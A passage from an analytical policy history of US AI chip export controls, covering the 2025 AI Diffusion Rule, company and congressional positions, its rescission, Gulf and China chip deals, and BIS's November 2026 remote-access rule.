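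Anthropic made the case at greater length in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to the Commerce Department on 29 April. The company called the rule "essential to winning strategic competition with China" and wanted new data centres to go up "in America and by American firms". It argued that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce to build on a large scale both at home and abroad. It also argued that foreign governments were offering generous subsidies, so without controls the US might come to depend on foreign data centres within three to five years, as it had on foreign solar panels and batteries.

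Anthropic devoted one paragraph of its comment to the misuse of AI. It reported that its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave better advice than earlier ones on key steps towards a biological weapon, but still made critical errors that limited its usefulness. It didn't discuss developers losing control of a model or ask for safety tests. These omissions are surprising from a company whose founders left OpenAI largely over safety, but Anthropic was writing to an administration that had revoked Biden's AI order on its first day. The comment is therefore better evidence of which arguments Anthropic expected to work than of what its staff feared.

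Anthropic overgeneralized when it wrote that countries under export controls would be stuck with older chips and could face training costs ten times higher by 2027. That describes China's position, but tier-two countries could buy the newest chips in limited numbers.

Anthropic also asked for changes, summarised in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025). It wanted tier-two countries with secure data centres to be able to get more chips through agreements with Washington, and BIS to have more money for enforcement. It also wanted to lower the licence-free allowance of 1,700 H100s, an order worth about $40 million, because smugglers could place many orders just below the limit.

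Anthropic had a commercial interest too. It sells no chips and rents most of its computing power from larger companies, so a rule that kept scarce chips in America would have eased its shortage and held back foreign competitors. But the rule would also have restricted where its suppliers could build.

Think-tank supporters gave much the same reasons. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) advised the government to preserve America's lead in computing power, tackle smuggling to China and stop competitors from overtaking the US while still letting AI spread. Lennart Heim of RAND, who had earlier wanted to use chip exports to spread safety rules, published a guide to the rule in January. The question in its subtitle is whether export controls can create a US-led global AI ecosystem.

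### The influence of AI safety groups

Some opponents suspected that people close to the AI safety movement had shaped the rule. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, suggested in *America Last* (2025) that the chip allocations were either arbitrary or the work of think tanks with no experience of the industry. He named the Center for American Progress, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), but offered no evidence. *The AI Arms Race* (2026), a RealClearPolicy opinion piece hostile to Amodei, complains that Anthropic hired former Biden officials, including Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic aide who went on to run the AI Safety Institute.

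The connections are real. Chhabra and Ben Buchanan both worked at CSET, at Georgetown University, before they joined Biden's White House. CSET began in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, which was also the main funder of AI safety work. In a letter to Raimondo, the Senate Commerce Committee cited a 2023 Politico article about a "billionaire-backed network" of AI advisers in Washington, but in connection with Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, not the chip rule.

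This evidence shows shared careers, funding and ideas, but not that a safety organisation drafted any part of the rule. Chhabra joined Anthropic after he had left the government. A CSET background is also weak evidence of an official's motives, because much of the centre's research is about competition with China. Chhabra himself gave the denial rationale when he testified for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in December 2025, describing computing power as the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap with the US (Chhabra 2025).

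BIS protected model weights and left small amounts of computing power alone, much as Heim and Cullen O'Keefe had proposed, but it left out the incident reports they wanted. This suggests that if safety advocates influenced the rule, they had much more success with security against theft than with the safety of the models themselves.

### Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft

Nvidia objected to the whole rule. In a statement on the day the rule came out, it described a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret" that would rig the market while posing as an "anti-China" measure. It argued that America had won its lead by competing and sharing its technology, and would lose that lead by holding back. It also complained that the rule covered technology found in ordinary gaming PCs. This was misleading, because outside tier three BIS had exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

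Few companies had more to lose than Nvidia, which had over 80 per cent of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the main type of AI chip, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia earned more abroad than in the US and got 17 per cent of its revenue from China, according to a second Fortune article (2025).

Oracle began its campaign against the rule before publication. Oracle's Glueck (2024), in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, predicted that the draft would hand most of the world's AI business to China. Glueck (2025), in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, nevertheless accepted part of the frontier-risk rationale. He said the US must control two things abroad: the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and frontier models that might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He wanted officials to find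 out who owned and used the very largest data centres, which draw too much power to hide. He wanted them to leave ordinary cloud computing alone because uses such as a bank's fraud detection or a hospital's software, he said, threaten nobody.

A policy based only on fear of the technology would look more like that proposal than like the country tiers, because the proposal is based on the size of a cluster and how it is used. Glueck didn't say who would inspect a large data centre in a country that refused inspection. On diversion, he mostly argued that American cloud companies know where their chips are. That may be true of Oracle, but the rule also had to deal with foreign companies that bought chips outright.

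He also disliked the percentage limits on universal validated end users. A company that added chips for video games in Texas could place more chips in Malaysia, although the games had no bearing on how dangerous the Malaysian chips were. Oracle had particular reason to object because its fleet was smaller than Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's. Its 7 per cent therefore amounted to fewer chips, probably too few for its plans in Malaysia.

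In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, published on 27 February 2025, Microsoft praised and wanted to keep the rule's security standards and its checks on data-centre operators, and asked for more resources for the Commerce Department. But it wanted to abolish the caps and stop putting friendly countries in tier two. It wrote that customers in those countries had begun to doubt they could buy enough computing power in future, and that they would turn to China, as many countries had for 5G networks.

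This position served Microsoft's interests. It planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the US, so the 50 per cent floor would have restricted it little. The caps were a bigger problem, since it had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland. Strict security rules are also probably easier for Microsoft to meet than for a small local competitor. But its proposal makes sense apart from those interests. If the purpose is to stop theft and smuggling, inspecting each data centre is a more direct way to do it than counting a country's chips.

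### Congress

The dispute crossed party lines at first. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, recalled that he and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had urged Biden not to adopt the rule, according to KVIA, a Texas television station. Moolenaar, another Republican, had supported it.

By April the Republican opposition was better organised. Seven senators led by Pete Ricketts wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in a letter that appears in Senator Roger Wicker's *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). They praised Trump's commitment to "American dominance in the tech sector" and warned that tier-two buyers would turn to cheap Chinese substitutes or build their own technology beyond the reach of American controls. They also wrote that only the 18 partners would have access to American technology,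 which was wrong because tier two had a licence-free allowance. On 30 April a group of House members, including Representative McCormick (2025), asked Lutnick to withdraw the rule or change its basic structure.

Critics at Brookings, a Washington think tank, described the limits on the middle tier as a "government-mandated global compute scarcity". This differs from the senators' complaint. If China could replace the missing chips, there would be no global scarcity, only a loss for American companies. In any given country, the more the rule caused one of these harms, the less it would cause the other.

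### Whether China could supply the chips

Amodei and Pottinger pointed out in January 2025 that there were no noteworthy clusters of Huawei's Ascend AI chips outside China, and concluded that China was struggling to meet its own needs. They also quoted the head of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, who expected the restrictions on such machines to leave China 10 to 15 years behind.

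The missing clusters are weak evidence of what companies would have done under a cap. Until January 2025, a company in Poland or Malaysia could buy as many Nvidia chips as it liked, so it had little reason to consider Huawei.

Anthropic gave more direct evidence in its April comment, which compared the two companies' chips. The last column below converts its figures at the H100's rate of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

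| Chip | Operations per second (trillions) | Power (watts) | Operations per watt (trillions per second) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 312 | 400 | 0.78 | 0.3 |
| Huawei Ascend 910 (2019) | 320 | 350 | 0.91 | 0.3 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (2024) | 780 | 750 | 1.04 | 0.8 |
| Nvidia GB200 (2024) | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 | 2.5 |

Huawei had kept up with Nvidia in 2019 and 2020 and then fallen well behind. Matching one Nvidia GB200 would take about 3.2 of Huawei's 910C chips and twice the electricity. Glueck replied that a buyer can make up for weaker GPUs by using more of them, which he called "Mario's Law". Huawei did this in its CloudMatrix system, which links 384 chips, and Anthropic conceded that Huawei's complete systems could match or even beat Nvidia's. But Huawei would have to make about three times as many chips as Nvidia to provide the same computing power,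 and production was its main weakness. According to Anthropic, only 20 per cent of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips came out without defects.

Chinese customers were also still buying American chips. Anthropic cited reports that they had ordered 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, worth $16 billion, before the Trump administration restricted that chip in April 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay below the American limits, and it has about a fifth of the raw computing power of Huawei's 910C. That comparison understates the H20's usefulness, because it has fast memory and runs Nvidia's software. Still, orders on that scale suggest that Huawei either had too few chips or had chips that Chinese customers did not much want.

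Later figures mostly support Anthropic's position in the short term. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for China. If all of them were 910Cs, they would equal about 158,000 H100s, or roughly the caps for three tier-two countries. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, equal to about 473,000 H100s. Malaysian developers alone were planning space for about 1.1 million H100s by 2027, more than Huawei could have filled even by exporting every chip it made.

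Huawei did look for foreign customers. On 19 May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project using 3,000 of its Ascend chips, but withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later. Even if all 3,000 had been 910Cs, they would have used about 5 per cent of the rule's cap for a single country.

The planned growth for 2026 partly supports the opponents' argument. Glueck had argued that the caps would create a "global vortex of capital and demand" for Chinese manufacturers, and Huawei might well have used the income to catch up within ten years. In the near term, though, Huawei was short of the best chipmaking machines, which foreign customers could not sell it, rather than money. Anthropic cited a forecast that China would invest $76 billion in chipmaking in 2025 and 2026, more than any other country.

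So the disagreement is partly about time. Amodei expected the decisive advances by about 2027, so his argument required only that Huawei be unable to relieve the shortage before then. Microsoft was thinking of 5G, where Huawei built its position over a decade. A reader who accepts every figure above could still agree with either, depending on how soon they expect AI to transform the economy and the balance of military power.

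### What DeepSeek changed

A week after the White House released the rule, DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model with open weights that came close to the best American ones. Glueck warned that foreign customers could now build on models like DeepSeek's and rent computing power from Chinese cloud companies that the rule did not cover. But he also wrote that the US still led and that the advance was more evolution than revolution.

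Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion. It noted that DeepSeek had bought 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the US restricted them, and that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had called the embargo on high-end chips the company's main constraint. Liang thought Chinese labs might need up to four times as much computing power as American labs to get the same result. Anthropic also cited Epoch AI's estimate that since late 2021 American labs had increased their training computation about fivefold a year, and Chinese labs about threefold.

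R1 showed that a Chinese company could build a very good model with limited hardware, but it changed very little about who would supply the hardware for foreign data centres. DeepSeek had used American chips, so its success did not show that China could export its own. A company in Jakarta could download R1 and run it on Nvidia chips bought under the small-order allowance.

### Early May and the announcement

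In the first week of May, news organisations reported that the administration would abandon the rule. MeriTalk reported that a BIS spokesperson confirmed the plan on 7 May, called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one that "ensures American AI dominance". Nvidia welcomed the news the same day, as did Senator Pete Ricketts (2025), who wanted a new rule that would bring in more partners and keep China from capturing the world market. On 8 May the heads of OpenAI, AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave, along with Microsoft's president, urged Cruz's committee to take a hands-off approach to AI, according to Lima-Strong (2025) in *Transcript*.

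The Carnegie Endowment noted competing factions inside the administration and argued for repairing the tiers. It proposed moving Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the whole EU into the top group, raising India's cap, dropping the 7 per cent limit, and cutting the licence-free allowance from 1,700 H100s to about 300. It warned that without some general system, smugglers would move to whichever country had no controls, and officials would be overwhelmed by dozens of separate negotiations.

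On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rescission. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two main reasons. The requirements would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, and they would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Protests from Warsaw and Brussels had already suggested such damage. Kessler told enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries.

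The complaint that the rule was complex was fair, though sometimes exaggerated. Nvidia put its length at more than 200 pages and Glueck at 168, but the printed rule fills 41. The term "downgrading" fits the rule's treatment of Poland and Malaysia but not of the Gulf states, for which it loosened some controls.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, gave his own explanation at an investment forum in Riyadh the same day, saying that export controls had never been meant to cover friends and allies. The forum came at the start of a presidential tour that led to new chip agreements in the Gulf. In June Sacks also played down the risk of smuggling, saying that modern AI chips sit in racks weighing about two tons, so an inspector can visit and count them. Counting works for a large data centre that lets inspectors in, but it helps less when a reseller takes delivery of smaller servers and disappears.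 When the Malaysian Huawei project made the news, he wrote that the administration had rescinded the rule just in time. A few weeks later Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make few chips.

### The guidance, and what BIS left out

*BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), by the law firm Akin Gump, summarises three documents that BIS issued with the announcement. Under one, an exporter might need a licence if it knew that a buyer would use the chips to train a model for a company based in China or another embargoed country, and that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Americans who helped with such training might need one too. In another, BIS listed warning signs of diversion and told companies to look more closely at new customers and cloud providers, especially those outside a group of close partners.

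In the third, BIS warned that Chinese companies had probably made Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips in breach of US export controls, since they had likely used American software or machinery. Under a regulation called General Prohibition 10, anyone anywhere who knowingly deals in such goods may also be breaking the law. The first version of the press release stated that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls, but BIS soon softened this to a warning about the "risks" of using them.

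Opponents of the rule had argued that customers who could not buy enough Nvidia chips would buy Huawei's. In response, BIS lifted the caps and, on the same day, threatened customers who still chose Huawei. It evidently doubted that better products alone would keep foreign data centres using American chips.

Denial and the main rationale therefore both survived the change of policy. The announcement ends with a promise that the US will "maintain global AI dominance". But the emphasis within that rationale shifted. BIS kept the aim of getting other countries to use American technology but did not mention keeping half of a company's chips in the United States. In July, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, agreed that the rule had been too complicated but wanted a replacement that kept AI's "center of gravity" in the United States, according to the Senate Banking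 Committee (2025).

BIS dropped the frontier-risk rationale almost entirely. It did not mention terrorists, stolen weights or the time governments might need to study new models. It stopped enforcing the control on model weights and the security standards that came with validated status, although Microsoft, which opposed the caps, had asked it to keep the standards. BIS mentioned weapons of mass destruction in its training guidance, but only in connection with companies from embargoed countries. The older bans on exports for weapons programmes still applied to everyone.

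### Unenforced but still law

BIS had not repealed the rule. Removing a regulation generally takes another regulation, and BIS wrote only that it planned to publish one. In the web version of its announcement, BIS said it was announcing a rescission, but in the PDF it said it was initiating one.

In November 2025 Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, whether this was proper. The GAO replied on 12 May 2026, a year after the announcement, that Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to rescind the rule, which remained legally in effect. Commerce argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. The GAO disagreed, because Commerce had set aside the whole rule for everyone and had itself said that this would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace". The GAO concluded that the decision was itself a rule,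 which the Congressional Review Act required Commerce to submit to Congress before it took effect. Warren had the opinion printed in the Congressional Record (2026) a week later.

The opinion did not force BIS to do anything. Congress could in principle have voted to overturn the non-enforcement policy, but Trump could have vetoed the resolution. A dealer who sent 60,000 H100s to Poland without a licence would have broken the written law, protected only by BIS's promise not to enforce it. Sending 1,000 to the UAE under the small-order exception would have been legal as the law was written, but in the GAO's view BIS had suspended that exception with the rest of the rule. The law firm Pillsbury told clients after the decision that the rule was still in force and that they had no legally valid exemption from it.

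## US chip policy after the rescission, May 2025 to December 2026

For eighteen months after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, the United States had no general policy on how many AI chips other countries could buy. Officials went back to dealing with governments and companies one at a time, first in the Gulf and later, more surprisingly, in China. In November 2026 BIS issued a new general rule. The officials who made these decisions disliked the 2025 rule and were free to drop any part of it, so the parts they kept or rebuilt suggest what they found useful in it. Their choices can't settle what the rule was originally meant to achieve, because they didn't write it.

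### Chips for the Gulf

On 15 May 2025, two days after the rescission announcement, President Trump and the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, presented plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with 5,000 megawatts of data centres. The campus could run about 3.3 million H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each, which is 67 times the rule's cap for the whole country. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies building in the UAE would get the rest.

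Nvidia's GB300, then its newest data-centre chip, has a TPP of about 60,000, about 3.8 times that of an H100. If G42 took its whole share in GB300s, it would add about 379,000 H100-equivalents in one year. Under the rule, G42 could have had about 320,000 in total by 2027, if validated.

The Emiratis promised to align their security regulations with American ones and to prevent diversion. They also promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The first promise serves the denial rationale, but the second has nothing to do with smuggling. Like the old requirement that American companies with universal status keep half their chips at home, it would put at least half the computing capacity in the United States, but with a foreign government helping to pay for it.

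The Commerce Department was slow to grant the licences. In September 2025 it let Microsoft ship the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, or about 19,000 H100s, to the UAE. In November it allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company founded that May, to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each. Commerce said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but gave no details in its announcement. Nvidia had already agreed to supply Humain with 18,000 GB300s in a first phase and several hundred thousand chips over five years.

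Each of the November licences covered the equivalent of about 133,000 H100s. The 2025 rule would have allowed a nationally validated company about 100,000 by the end of 2025 and 270,000 a year later, so the two Gulf companies' first licences were similar in size to what they might have received under the rule. The process changed more. Under the rule, a company could try to meet BIS's published requirements for validated status without its head of state's help. The new arrangements favoured governments with money to invest and the president's attention, which put the UAE in a better position than Portugal.

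The Emiratis accepted demanding conditions in the agreements because they badly wanted Nvidia's chips. This is also partial evidence against the prediction, made by opponents of the rule, that countries facing American conditions would buy from China instead. The evidence is only partial because the Emiratis were bargaining for very large quantities, and a buyer willing to accept conditions might still have refused to buy under a cap.

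### A policy of selling more

The White House set out its wider approach in *Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, which begins by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan largely favoured selling abroad over restricting exports, the two conflicting aims within the lead rationale. It called for exporting the full American "stack", from chips to models and applications, to any country willing to join an American AI alliance.

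An executive order issued the same day created the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies would propose packages that combined chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications for particular countries. The government would support the packages it chose with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The programme encourages dependence on American suppliers more directly than the Diffusion Rule, which set conditions on foreign purchases. It subsidises American sales, and a customer that buys a whole package would find it harder to change suppliers than one that buys only chips.

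The plan also called for officials to explore ways of verifying where chips are, which BIS had suggested doing with timing signals in 2025. It called for allies to adopt American controls and not to sell China products that American companies were barred from selling there, and it raised the possibility of tariffs and wider use of the foreign direct product rule if they refused.

The plan recommended government testing of frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. But it did not cite these dangers as a reason to withhold chips from friendly countries. Someone could take the dangers seriously and still prefer this approach, because DNA screening would catch a person in Portugal trying to make a biological weapon more directly than a limit on the country's data centres would.

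### Selling to China for a share

The administration then loosened the controls on China. It had restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, but in July it told the company that it would grant licences, and in August it arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". He was applying the lead rationale to China, the main target of the denial rationale. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, so US policy alone could not create that dependence.

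In December Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, a much better chip than the H20. Its total processing performance (TPP) is the same as the H100's and nearly seven times the H20's, and it has more memory than either. The government would take 25 per cent of the sales, which it collected as an import tariff when the chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan.

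BIS wrote the change into the regulations in January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Its conditions protected American buyers as well as American security. An exporter had to show that the sale would not delay orders from customers in the United States or take up factory capacity needed for their chips. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what American customers received. The Chinese buyer also had to screen its own customers so that barred organisations could not use the chips remotely.

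The limit of half of American sales could be generous. If Nvidia shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 200,000 to China, provided BIS licensed them. That is four times as many as the 2025 rule would have let ordinary licence applicants in Poland buy, combined, over three years.

Defenders of this policy argued that the H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best, so the United States would keep its lead while earning money that might otherwise go to Huawei. This was close to the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan had rejected in 2022. Supporters of strict denial had good reason to object, because a chip that was old by American standards was still better than most of what China could make and could still train military models. The January 2026 policy makes it hard to explain the rescission as simply a narrower focus on China, because within eight months of the rescission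 the administration was also letting China buy better chips.

### India and the search for a replacement

India had hoped to bargain for the same access as Britain or Japan. In a joint trade statement in February 2026, India and the United States promised to "significantly increase" trade in technology products, including GPUs. The same month India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on chip and mineral supplies. Indian buyers had faced no licence requirement before the Diffusion Rule, and BIS was not enforcing the rule, so the statement did not free them from one. India, like Poland and the rest of tier two, had in effect recovered its access in May 2025.

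US officials kept looking for a general rule. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported a draft that would have required licences to export AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia soon began requiring its own permits for exports of American AI chips, presumably in part to show it could police such exports.

In March 2026 Reuters described a far broader draft. It would have sorted orders mainly by size, with light requirements for up to about 1,000 chips. For exports of 200,000 or more, officials were considering asking the buyer's country for security guarantees or investment in American data centres. Sorting by size would fit a policy concerned with dangerous clusters, but investment in American data centres would not make a cluster abroad any safer. The Commerce Department denied that it was returning to the Diffusion Rule, and withdrew the draft from White House review later that month.

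Leaving the Diffusion Rule on the books caused confusion. It had absorbed the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad into its worldwide system, and after BIS announced that it would not enforce the new restrictions, some companies were unsure whether the older requirement still applied. BIS said on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to the law-firm note *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore still needed a licence to buy an H100, but not to rent one.

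### Chips for rent

The gap dated back to at least 2009, when BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export. It reached the same conclusion in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer received results, but no chip or controlled software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS explicit power over remote access, but the executive branch took the next step.

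The new rule came out days after reports about ties between Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections.

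At CSIS's figure of about $25,000 per H100, $7.5 billion would buy 300,000 of them, six times a tier-two country's cap. Enforced caps would have made purchases on that scale much harder. Some of Megaspeed's purchases would still have escaped the caps, because it had been buying since 2023 and the restrictions were not due to apply until May 2025.

Indonesian officials raided the company's local subsidiary after the FBI asked for help tracing its chips. They found unused server racks with the GPUs missing, which suggests that nobody had installed the chips there. David Sacks had argued in 2025 that large chip racks are easy to find and count. The raid partly supports him, since the officials could see at once that something was wrong, but counting helps protect the chips only if someone does it before they are moved.

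### The rule of November 2026

BIS filed its new regulation on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to the agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies seldom announce that others wrote their regulations. The wording suggests that the White House wanted firmer control over chip policy than Commerce had exercised, though the release does not explain the arrangement.

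In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS writes "super intelligence" wherever earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", because a recent executive order requires the change. Despite the new term, the rule applies to the same classes of advanced chip as before, not only to some future, more powerful technology.

The rule removed most of the Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including the worldwide licence requirement. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also removed several licence exceptions and the export classification for model weights. Without that classification, a developer no longer needs a licence under the 2025 provisions to send the weights of a closed frontier model abroad.

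BIS kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule. One is the exception that lets private companies receive chips to develop, make or store them. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so BIS still has authority over chips made abroad, even those sold to French customers who normally need no licence. It needs that authority to regulate data centres everywhere, and would also need it to restrict another country at short notice.

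After the worldwide licence requirement ended, BIS restored the 2023 licence requirements for the countries on its lists of concern (groups D:1, D:4 and D:5), which include China and most of the Gulf. The UAE therefore permanently lost the Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders, and the rule's cap no longer applied to Poland.

### A licence that depends on the tenant

BIS's new licence requirement for data centres covers chips but not the renting of computing power, which BIS does not define as an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, another embargoed country or Macau, or to companies whose parent is based there. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS reviews applications case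 by case, as it has for H200 exports to China since January.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s or 200 of the newer GB300s (fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks). The Diffusion Rule let any small buyer in tier two import more than twice that much computing power each year without a licence.

The limit is tiny next to a frontier cluster, but it still allows useful training runs. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, which match the H100 in raw computing speed. A Chinese customer that rented 760 such chips could repeat that run in about five months without crossing the threshold. It could not come close to training a leading model of late 2026 on them, so the limit would do more to stop a Chinese company from keeping up than from developing useful models.

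BIS anticipated some ways of getting around the number. It adds together "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as one unit. Moving chips to restricted use later also requires a licence, even if the current holder was not part of the original sale, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by starting with permitted tenants and then switching. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid it either. Export rules often exempt foreign products that contain a small share of American content, but BIS allowed no such exemption here.

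Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about whether such past arrangements were legal are contestable. Operators have a fair complaint if BIS treats arrangements as suspect when it had allowed them in its own opinions since 2009.

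The biggest exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", which pick the products or videos that a customer sees. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance, which rents a large amount of computing capacity in Malaysia, runs one of the world's largest recommender systems for TikTok and also trains large language models. The same GPUs can do both jobs, so officials would have to track what a tenant was running from week to week, which is harder than counting chips, the weakness of the old caps.

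The control also appears not to cover Chinese companies that rent chips in data centres inside the United States. BIS describes its target as computing power in foreign data centres, and it requires the licence for exports and for transfers abroad. American officials can monitor a data centre more easily when it is in the United States, and the rent would go to an American company.

### Five countries, and an exclusion for American companies

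BIS also required a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the tenants were. It cited an unacceptable risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

The evidence for the risk is much stronger in southeast Asia than in Brazil. Megaspeed operated in southeast Asia, and Chinese companies rented large amounts of capacity there. Brazil may have been included because of TikTok's plans for a large data centre in the state of Ceará, but that would be an odd reason, since recommender systems are exempt.

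Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence, as long as the supplier reports the transactions. Suppose a Malaysian company and an American one each want 5,000 GB300s for neighbouring sites in Johor. The Malaysian company has to wait for BIS to approve a licence, while the American company can take delivery without one if its supplier files a report. Either company would need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese developer.

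Denial explains part of the difference. American police and courts can reach an American parent more easily than a Malaysian one, and American cloud companies have a lot to lose. But a French or Japanese company building in Johor gets no exclusion, even though BIS trusts both countries enough to require no licence for most orders there. An American headquarters doesn't rule out trouble. Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that American agencies gave it little help with its own investigations, especially in a case involving Super Micro, an American server supplier, according to Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*.

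The Diffusion Rule gave universal status to companies from all 18 partners if they met its security conditions. The new exclusion covers only American companies, sets no percentage limits and, in the five countries, requires reports instead of advance vetting. On this point, the 2026 rule favours American business more plainly than the Diffusion Rule did.

Another provision may affect countries that hope to design their own chips. BIS already required factories to presume that the most advanced logic chips were controlled data-centre chips unless evidence showed otherwise. The new rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a place that needs a licence for AI chips. BIS wants to stop companies from evading the controls through factories in third countries. But legitimate designers in Singapore or Malaysia may also find it harder to get their chips made, at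 a time when American policy gives them more reason to want an alternative to Nvidia.

### How the five countries and industry responded

In a statement on 16 November, Singapore's government called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies that used a link with Singapore to break other countries' laws. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, said the next day that she would seek "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reports that by 18 November Singapore and the US had agreed to follow up on arrangements for this access. Singapore was on the list even though it was a founding member of Pax Silica, an American technology alliance.

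Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that her country was "prepared" and did not want to become a transit point for chips bound for China. She promised closer checks on companies, particularly data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about its effects on investment. Three days before the rule came out, Malaysia had announced that it was checking with customs whether any imported chips had left the country and, if so, whether legally.

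These replies were much milder than Poland's in 2025. American officials had never told Poland what it had done wrong, whereas the southeast Asian governments already had investigations under way on their own territory. These governments also had reason to be polite, because the rule lists possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion: import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system, as well as sanctions on the companies involved.

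Industry mostly wanted to know what the rule meant. Ang reports that Serene Nah, Asia-Pacific head of the American data-centre company Digital Realty, pointed out that it was "still an interim rule". Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, emphasised the extra scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres. Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. It also urged companies to comment, by the 19 January 2027 deadline, on how BIS adds up the 12 million TPP.

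Nvidia also changed its position on smuggling. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted. According to PBS News, he testified at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, but he maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

### The two rules side by side

| | January 2025 rule | November 2026 rule |
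|---|---|---|
| Whose large orders need approval | Buyers outside the US and 18 partners | Buyers in the older country groups and five named countries, and data centres anywhere with large Chinese or other embargoed tenants |
| Main tests | Location, parent's headquarters and quantity | Location, parent's headquarters and who uses the computing power |
| Stated reasons | Misuse by hostile states and terrorists, theft of weights, diversion | Military and intelligence uses by companies from embargoed countries, diversion |
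| Closed model weights | Licence above 10^26 training operations | No specific control |
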